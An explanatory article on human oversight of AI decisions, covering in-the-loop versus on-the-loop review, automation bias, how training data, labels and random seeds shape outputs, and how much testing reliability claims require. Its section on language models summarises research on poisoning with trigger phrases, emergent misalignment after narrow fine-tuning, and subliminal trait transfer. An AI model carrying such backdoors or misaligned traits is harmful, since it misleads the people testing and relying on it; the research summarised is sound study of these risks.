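# Human judgement in AI-enabled decisions: when it is needed and where it cannot be removed

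## What human judgement in the loop means

In an AI-enabled system, a trained model supplies a prediction, recommendation, decision or action. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspicious scans, lenders use them to score applicants, and software developers give them long tasks to carry out largely on their own. Keeping a "human in the loop" means keeping a person somewhere in that process, usually to approve what the system proposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as common advice in fields from healthcare to business, and European lawmakers have written versions of it into law. How much the person adds, and whether they could safely be removed, depends a good deal on what the phrase means in a given case.

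Human oversight is the wider term, covering any arrangement in which people monitor a system, assess its outputs and can change or stop them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as at least one human operator actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. It calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" only when it has a tangible good influence on outcomes, such as preventing harm. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as the forms an intervention can take. Someone who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can stop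 it, but never notices a mistake, meets the basic definition of oversight without being effective.

### How a system reaches a decision

Suppose a hospital system reads 1,000 head scans a day for signs of bleeding and gets 950 right. The figures are invented, but the task is real. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to show where people are positioned in relation to an AI tool.

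Long before any patient arrives, someone collects old scans, and radiologists label each one as showing a bleed or not, which produces the training data. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the model's answers match the radiologists' labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down what a bleed looks like, but people decide whose scans to include, what to count as a bleed when two radiologists disagree, and when the model is good enough to install.

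When a patient comes in, a doctor orders a scan, and the image is the model's input. The output is a probability of bleeding, say 0.3, with the suspect region marked. To turn that probability into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability above which the system or a person acts. This patient would go to the front of the queue if the threshold were 0.2 but would wait if it were 0.5. The last step is the action, when a clinician treats the patient or sends them home, with or without having looked at the image.

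In the arrangement that Gaube and colleagues describe, radiologists or emergency clinicians use the tool and make the urgent decisions, a senior radiologist audits them, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the loss of performance over time. These people act at very different speeds. A radiologist can correct a patient's report before it does harm. A developer who notices accuracy falling over several weeks can retrain the model, and a compliance officer can insist on it, but neither helps patients who have already been harmed. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

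Of the 1,000 scans read each day, 950 are read correctly and 50 are not, but nobody knows in advance which 50. The total also doesn't show how many of the errors are missed bleeds and how many are false alarms, which affect patients very differently. If a reviewer spent three minutes on every scan, one day's scans would take 50 hours. The hospital must either pay more than six people to re-read everything or find a way to choose which scans a person sees.

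### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary of humans "in the loop" comes from the control of moving machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance when a computer does part of the work. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which the computer runs the machine for a while and a person monitors it and steps in from time to time. Engineers trace the idea of "levels of automation" to this report. The levels range from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the person. The loop was a circuit in which signals travelled from sensors to a controller and instructions travelled back to motors, and a longer circuit could include a person.

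Since then the phrase "human in the loop" has acquired other meanings. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three traditions. In aviation, the person in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise grave actions; and in machine learning, to give feedback that the model learns from. One writer may therefore use the phrase for an annotator who labels pictures, and another for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

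*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, sorts weapons into three categories that carry over well to other fields. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

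*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the general distinction most clearly. A person is in the loop if no decision comes out without their contribution, and on the loop if decisions come out by default but the person can prevent or change them. A hospital can tell which one it has by checking what happens to reports when the reviewer goes to lunch. If the reports pile up, the reviewer is in the loop. If they go out as usual, the reviewer is on the loop at best, and if nobody could have stopped a report in time, people are out of the loop.

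The change from gate to switch is only one step on the ladder of automation, but it reverses what happens when the reviewer does not respond. In the version that Sheridan and two co-authors published in 2000, which Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". An unanswered suggestion is therefore not carried out at level 5 but is carried out at level 6, which is most of the difference for a tired reviewer with a long queue.

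Neither position guarantees that the person does any good. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when it has become routine, and they point out that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop without overseeing anything. Human Rights Watch similarly classed a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the operator might as well have been absent.

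Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "loop" altogether. *Humanwashing* argues that systems which make decisions about people contain no loop, because information comes in from many places and the outcome does not normally flow back to them, whereas an instruction does flow back to a robot's arm. It adds that being "kept in the loop" by a colleague means only hearing the news, without being expected to act on it, and that suppliers profit from the confusion. This criticism of the metaphor seems right, but it does less to undermine the distinction between a gate and a switch, which depends only on what happens when the person does nothing.

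*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a newer label, "over the loop", for people who set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. They can cover any number of cases, but they see harm to an individual late, so they cannot step in when the system misreads a patient's scan. Baum and Laux would call periodic review a delayed form of "on the loop", but this disagreement is about terminology.

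The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found near-universal agreement that in the loop is the current default in industry, and a widespread expectation that companies will move to on the loop as confidence grows. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, make that default harder to maintain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action over a long task "impossible by construction". That is a little too strong, since many agents do stop to ask for permission. But Mitchell and colleagues report that users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, so approval becomes mostly a formality.

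### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the role left to human operators in chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator's remaining job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

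Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they look. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch over a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade with disuse and a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

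Her most awkward point is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer uses more factors and works faster, the operator cannot retrace its work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

It is not clear how far this applies to the scan reader. The vigilance results concern rare events on a quiet display, whereas 50 errors in 1,000 is one scan in twenty, and a radiologist who reads each image is doing the task rather than watching a dial. The point about checking does apply, and the problem gets worse as the system improves, because a reviewer who disagrees with a very accurate system has more reason to doubt their own reading. Bainbridge still thought a substantial human part would always remain, because efficiency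 is not the only criterion. In her view, some tasks cost more to automate than the automation is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

### Advice, decisions and judgement

A system gives advice when a person decides after seeing its output, and it makes an automated decision when the output takes effect by itself. The distinction is less clear in practice because people tend to follow what the machine proposes, which is known as automation bias. The EDPS gives the example of the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove they deferred to it, since officers who thought for themselves would also follow a recommendation they agreed with. An outside observer cannot tell deference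 from agreement, which is a good reason to adopt the EDPS's recommendation that organisations treat a system as if it ran autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Even a score alone can count as a decision in law. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice ruled this way on credit scores in a case known as *SCHUFA*.

Prediction estimates a fact that isn't yet known, such as whether a scan shows a bleed or whether a prisoner will reoffend. Judgement is deciding what matters in a case and what to do about it. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who has a score estimating the risk that a prisoner will commit another crime but must still decide whether to grant parole. The EDPS gives the example of a photograph, where confirming that it shows a person driving is quick classification, but deciding whether it shows an infraction takes judgement. Similarly, a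 model may put the chance of a bleed at 0.3, but that estimate doesn't determine whether to operate on a frail patient who has said she wants no more surgery. The boundary between prediction and judgement does shift, since a model trained on thousands of past rulings can predict what a judge would decide. But someone would still have to decide whether those rulings are the right ones to copy.

### Four senses of "cannot"

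People who say that a hospital or an army cannot remove the person from a decision may mean that the law forbids it, that nobody could be held responsible for the result, that nobody can show the system is reliable enough, or that the question is about aims rather than facts. These claims need different evidence, and a reply to one often does not address the others.

The legal claim is the easiest to check. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires at least two competent people to verify critical decisions based on remote biometric identification, with exceptions for some police and border work, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. One participant in the *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* interviews worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. Such requirements apply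 however good the technology gets, although legislatures can later change them.

The claim about responsibility concerns who is responsible for a mistake. Human Rights Watch argued that if a weapon picks its own target and kills unlawfully, it would be hard and arguably unfair to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable, and nobody can punish a robot. Better accuracy makes such cases rarer, but there is still nobody to hold liable when they happen. This worry is partly why people demand "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its acts can be traced to a person who understood it.

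The reliability reason for keeping a reviewer is a lack of evidence that the system is reliable enough, and that evidence could in principle be gathered. If the scan reader improved from 950 correct readings to 999 and sustained that for years across many hospitals, this reason would weaken and might disappear.

Good results, however many, cannot establish what a system should aim for. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed bleed, and even a perfect record of past scans does not contain the answer. People therefore have a reason to set the threshold, though not obviously a reason to look at every scan.

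### The argument from reliability

Most of the case for human review rests on reliability. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Training data, parameters and inputs fix a system's outputs. Nobody wrote rules for them that a person could read.
2. Anyone who wants to use the system in a new setting must therefore show that it is reliable there.
3. Tests show reliability only for conditions like those of the tests.
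4. Explanations of the system's outputs do not close the gap.
5. A reviewer catches the errors that remain.

Therefore a person must review the outputs wherever errors are grave.

Mitchell and colleagues make much of this argument about AI agents. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and most organisations cannot afford thorough testing. Someone must therefore supervise the agent while it runs. Article 14 similarly directs oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that those other requirements are in Articles 9 to 13 and Article 15, starting with risk management.

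The conclusion needs both the first four premises, which are about the system, and the fifth, which is about people. If the first four are true, it follows only that the hospital does not know how its scan reader will do on next month's patients, not that a radiologist who sees the output would do better. If the radiologist corrects 30 of the day's 50 errors but also overturns 40 correct readings, the hospital ends the day with 940 correct readings instead of 950. Mitchell and colleagues accept the case for supervision but doubt that people will do it well, because long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight requires.

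The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), the international forum of data protection authorities, resolved that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a badly designed or misapplied system. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until it is fixed. If so, the argument covers only systems that are good enough to install but still need some human oversight. The EDPS does not say how often "frequent" is, but 50 corrections a day may already be too many for a scan reader.

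## How AI outputs depend on training data and parameters

The argument from reliability begins with the claim that training data, parameters and inputs fix a system's outputs. This is close to true by definition, because a trained model is a function:

output = f(input; parameters)

A model's parameters stay the same from case to case until someone retrains it, so only the input changes. If a hospital gives the model the same scan twice, it gets the same probability of bleeding both times. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, but the input and the parameters still determine each word's probability.

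The parameters come from data, an objective and random choices. The objective, which engineers call the loss, measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers, usually averaged over all the training examples. A training program starts with random parameter values, goes through the examples in random order, and repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Changing the examples, the objective or the random starting values can change the parameters, and therefore the model's output for the same person.

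### A lender's cut-off

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income is above a cut-off, set halfway between the average income of past borrowers who repaid and the average income of those who defaulted. The cut-off is the model's only parameter. In one sample of past borrowers, those who repaid earned 40,000 a year on average and those who defaulted earned 20,000, so the cut-off is 30,000. In another sample, the averages are 44,000 and 24,000, so the cut-off is 34,000. The first model approves an applicant who earns 32,000 and the second rejects the same applicant, although nobody has made a mistake.

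Most applicants would get the same decision from either model. Both would refuse someone who earns 25 and approve someone who earns 50. The choice of sample changes the decision only for people who earn between 30 and 34. That could be one applicant in twenty, and the two models may still be equally accurate overall.

Other faults would affect both models equally, so comparing the models would not reveal them. If both samples date from years when jobs were plentiful, both cut-offs may be too low in a recession. If the lender's records count anyone who paid a week late as a defaulter, both models predict late payment rather than default.

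### Where the data come from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a model works on X-rays from hospitals that did not supply its training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained pneumonia detectors on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

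| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a pooled set of new images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the jointly trained detector scored 0.931, far above anything in the table. Pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%), so knowing which hospital took an image helps greatly in predicting whether it shows pneumonia. Sorting the images by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, scores 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

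This shows that the detectors could have used the hospital as a shortcut, but not that they did. To find out, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the detector did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the detector's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

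The detector trained on the hospitals' pooled data also had the best score in Indiana, so pooling did not necessarily make it worse. That score is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the true value could plausibly lie between 0.745 and 0.885. The clearer problem was the score of 0.931, which would have misled any hospital that relied on it when buying the detector.

### What the labels measure

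A developer can collect data from the right patients and still train a model to predict the wrong thing. Many US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of them at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the training data labelled each patient with the cost of their care.

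The tool predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so someone who checked the predictions against the labels would have found little wrong. The tool predicted need much less well. At the score that put patients forward for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. The model reproduced this gap although its inputs did not include race.

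Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. Doctors decided on enrolment for many patients, but this raised the share of Black patients only slightly. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score.

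Courts and prisons have a similar problem with reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) notes that some risk tools, including the much-debated COMPAS, use re-arrest as the label. An arrest is not a conviction, and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Singh and Castillo worked on RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Its label is stricter because it counts only people who receive a new prison sentence and start serving it within five years of release. Even this label takes legal work to establish, since people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term.

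Singh and Castillo worked with researchers from the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a labelling program, which they used to build a dataset of 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data. They then fitted simple scoring models and tested them on everyone released in 2019. The new models missed 17% of those who reoffended, compared with RisCanvi's 84%, but wrongly flagged 43% of those who did not reoffend, compared with RisCanvi's 5%. The larger dataset is probably not the whole explanation, because the new objective gave equal weight to errors on reoffenders and errors on everyone else, and changing the objective can change who is flagged even when the data stays the same.

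### What chance decides

Two developers can use the same data, labels and objective and still get different models, because training involves random numbers. A single number, the seed, determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test cases like the training data. These models may behave very differently on other cases.

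One study trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

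The same thing happened with a clinical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test images. A clinic with that camera could therefore get a better or worse version by luck, and the standard test would not show which one it had.

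For individual people, the matching idea is predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses this term for when a prediction problem allows competing models that make conflicting predictions. It also proposes a measure called ambiguity, which is based on how many people receive conflicting predictions from any of the competing models. In the lender's case, these are the applicants who earn between 30 and 34.

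Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how far one patient's score can move. They simulated patients whose true risk they knew and trained each kind of model 100 times. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for all of them, between 72% and 74%. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, they recorded the width of the range that held the middle 95% of the estimates:

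| What changed between trainings | Logistic regression | Larger neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample of 500 patients | 26 points | 49 points |
| A fresh sample of 5,000 patients | 8 points | 15 points |
| The seed only, same 500 patients | 0 points | 14 points |

The seed has no effect on the logistic regression, a much simpler model, because Miller and Blume fitted it by a method without random steps. With 500 patients, the seed's effect on neural networks is less than a third as large as the effect of new data, although Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable. A wide range of estimates does not always change the decision. In real records of heart attack patients, the network's estimates varied most for patients at high risk. Much of this variation was well above the 7% threshold for action, so those patients would have counted as high-risk whichever version of the network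 a hospital installed.

How often equally good models disagree about people has to be measured. Two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 can agree about as few as 40, if their errors don't overlap, or as many as all 100, if they are wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on agreement for any number of models, then compared 78 scoring models of similar accuracy and fairness for the Catalan prisons. Two models picked at random agreed about 91% of inmates, well above the limit, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%, even though they gave quite different weights to facts such as a prisoner's education. The disagreements were mostly about people near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

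A case from a real admissions office closely resembles the lender example. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used the same method to build two models that predicted who would get into a selective American university. They trained one model on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Across all applicants, the average difference was about one and a half tenths.

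Lee and colleagues showed admissions officers one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant. Seeing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The officers seem to have kept most of the arbitrary difference between the scores from affecting admissions. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error still allows an effect of about one percentage point, which would be a sizeable advantage to gain from the choice of training years.

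A developer can use these methods to look for arbitrary decisions before they affect anyone, by training the model several times and checking whose result changes. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends the approach for European regulation, partly because it works with any kind of model. The repeated training takes little computation for a scoring model with 43 inputs, but a great deal for a model that takes months to train.

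### Small causes in language models

The larger network in Miller and Blume's simulation had 33,841 parameters, while large language models have billions. Developers first train these models on huge quantities of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A tiny part of the data can have a large effect on these models, sometimes one that nobody would guess from reading that data.

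Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 malicious documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while its output was otherwise normal. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training text, but this did not weaken the effect. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but the fault matters for reliability because a test would miss it unless the tester happened to use the phrase.

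Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, meaning ones its developers did not intend, to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and obtained the same effect from wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so skimming the training data may not reveal the problem.

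*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications of this finding with several kinds of training data and model, including models that reason step by step before they answer. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions draw out much more misalignment than others, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which ones.

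One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already play. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters. After narrow fine-tuning, 27.7% of the judged answers were misaligned. Blocking a small set of internal patterns that existed before the fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while blocking the same number of random patterns made no difference. Blocking these patterns is not yet a practical cure, because it also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and the evidence comes from a single model.

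Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although a person reading the training data would have found nothing about cats.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models anyone can download and found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test with wolves in place of cats, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training. With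 no instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% that Nief and colleagues give as the starting level.

Traits are therefore unlikely to spread widely this way by accident. Nief and colleagues could not determine whether this holds for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

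### Tracing an output back to its data

The direct way to find out which training examples an output depends on is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Suppose the lender's first sample had ten repayers with an average income of 40, and one of them earned 60. Removing that person lowers the average to 37.8 and the cut-off from 30 to 28.9.

Nobody can do this for each of the millions of documents behind a language model. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought a tool from statistics, the influence function, into machine learning to estimate the answer without retraining. For a training example z and a new case t, it estimates how much the loss on t would change if z had been left out:

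change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z responds to small changes in each parameter, and so how strongly z affected the parameter updates during training. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained values. Where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so removing one example moves them very little. ∇L(t) converts this movement into a change in the loss on the new case t.

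For the lender, the last two terms and the 1/n give the shift in the repayers' average. The borrower who earned 60 was 20 above the ten repayers' average of 40, so the estimated shift is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. This lowers the estimated average to 38 and the estimated cut-off from 30 to 29. The true cut-off is 28.9.

The estimate is good because the lender's loss has a simple bowl shape with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops near one of them rather than exactly at it. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries. Researchers use approximations, and these can misidentify the examples that mattered.

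In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still describe finding the training data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem. They adjust the model slightly to make a text it has produced more or less likely, then look for the training examples on which its loss changes most. This method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, in models whose training data they knew.

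Methods that trace an AI's answer to its training data are hard to check because usually nobody knows the correct source. *DataDignity* (2026) addresses this by training each model further on invented encyclopedia articles, so the researchers know which article supports each answer. It also includes decoys, which cover the same topic but lack the crucial fact, to help distinguish methods that find the source from those that merely find similar text. Even a correct match shows only which document supports an answer, not that the model would have answered differently without it.

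*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that attributing outputs to training data is limited when the data are proprietary. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans may be unable to trace a wrong reading to particular training scans, even with a perfect attribution method, because the supplier may not give it access to those scans.

### Does dependence make a system unreliable?

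AI outputs depend on training data and parameters, sometimes in ways that no one chose, but this does not by itself make them unreliable. Radiologists' judgements also depend on what they were taught, the patients they happened to see as trainees and the habits of their teachers, and two good radiologists will disagree about some borderline scans. A model's dependence on its training is in one respect easier to study than a person's, because researchers can retrain a model many times to see which outputs change, and they cannot do this with a radiologist.

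The comparison has limits. A hospital's radiologists trained in different places, so they make different mistakes and can catch some of each other's. If five hundred hospitals install the same model, they all get a system prone to the same mistakes. A radiologist can also notice that a type of image is unfamiliar and ask for help, whereas many models return a probability in the usual format whether or not their training data included similar images.

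More data and more varied data often make a model more reliable. In Miller and Blume's simulation, ten times as many patients cut the network's range from 49 points to 15. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image classifier that was first trained on 300 million pictures. It correctly classified 52% of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with 26% for the standard classifier, and two versions with different seeds disagreed half as often. Some of that improvement may come from the larger network rather than the extra pictures.

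More data of the same kind cannot correct a label that measures the wrong thing. At the hospital Obermeyer studied, ten times as many billing records would have predicted cost more accurately but left the sickest Black patients little better off. Extra clean text also did not protect the larger models Souly tested from poisoned documents.

It is useful to ask whether a system's users know what its outputs depend on, and whether its training covered the conditions in which they will use it. Zech's detector would have been less likely to mislead its buyers if they had known that one hospital had almost thirty times the other's rate of pneumonia. A clinic can find out whether the training data included images from its type of camera without understanding the model's parameters. The lender can check whether its past borrowers include anyone from a recession. If not, it has good reason to test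 the model on such borrowers before relying on it, but the gap alone does not show that the model would fail. Language models are harder to judge in this way because people can read the training data and still not foresee how the model will behave.

The first premise of the argument from reliability includes the claim that nobody wrote rules a person could read, which is true of neural networks but not of every trained model. The scoring models that Singh and Castillo fitted are short lists of whole-number points that a prison psychologist could add up by hand. This makes it easier to see what a prisoner's score depends on, but it does not show whether the label was right.

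Retraining can also help people decide which outputs to review. Staff in the Catalan prisons could spend more time on the roughly 30% of inmates about whom the 78 models disagree, and less on the rest. The results for those 30% depend on chance. This approach would not address errors that all the models share, because models trained on the same flawed label can all be wrong about the same patient or prisoner.

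## What testing can show about reliability

A hospital has to test an AI scan reader on scans whose correct readings it knows, because it cannot work out the system's reliability from its parameters. A claim such as "95% reliable" is too vague to test without a specific task, conditions of use, a maximum error rate and a level of confidence. The hospital might want to show, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than 1 bleed in 100 on head scans of adult emergency patients taken on its present scanners.

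The invented record of 950 correct readings out of 1,000 does not settle that claim. If those scans were a random sample, the overall error rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. But if only 100 of the patients had a bleed, the hospital learned about missed bleeds from only those 100 scans. A system that called every scan clear would have got 900 right and missed every bleed.

### The rule of three

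Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, and that a failure on one case makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n cases without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, a tester looks for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

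When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

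The hospital's system reads 30,000 scans in a month, but a radiologist taking three minutes a scan would need 1,500 hours to establish the right answers. The present system gets one scan in twenty wrong, so it would fail such a test almost at once. Testing the more modest claim about missed bleeds takes much less work. It requires about 300 scans that show a bleed, and the system must miss none of them. If one patient in ten has a bleed, the hospital sees that many in three days.

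### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. It used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

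That is the easiest case because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure the failure rate to within 20% and to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. All the figures are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
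|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance grows as failures become rarer and as the difference in safety between the cars and human drivers shrinks. If the cars were only 5% less deadly than human drivers, showing this would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars were safe enough by test-driving alone before selling them.

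Ten years later, one company has almost driven the first distance in the table. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reported 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had on the same roads. In the figures to March, when the reduction was 94%, its cars had roughly 3 such crashes, compared with about 50 expected at the human rate. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Waymo did not report fatal crashes separately, because it had not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

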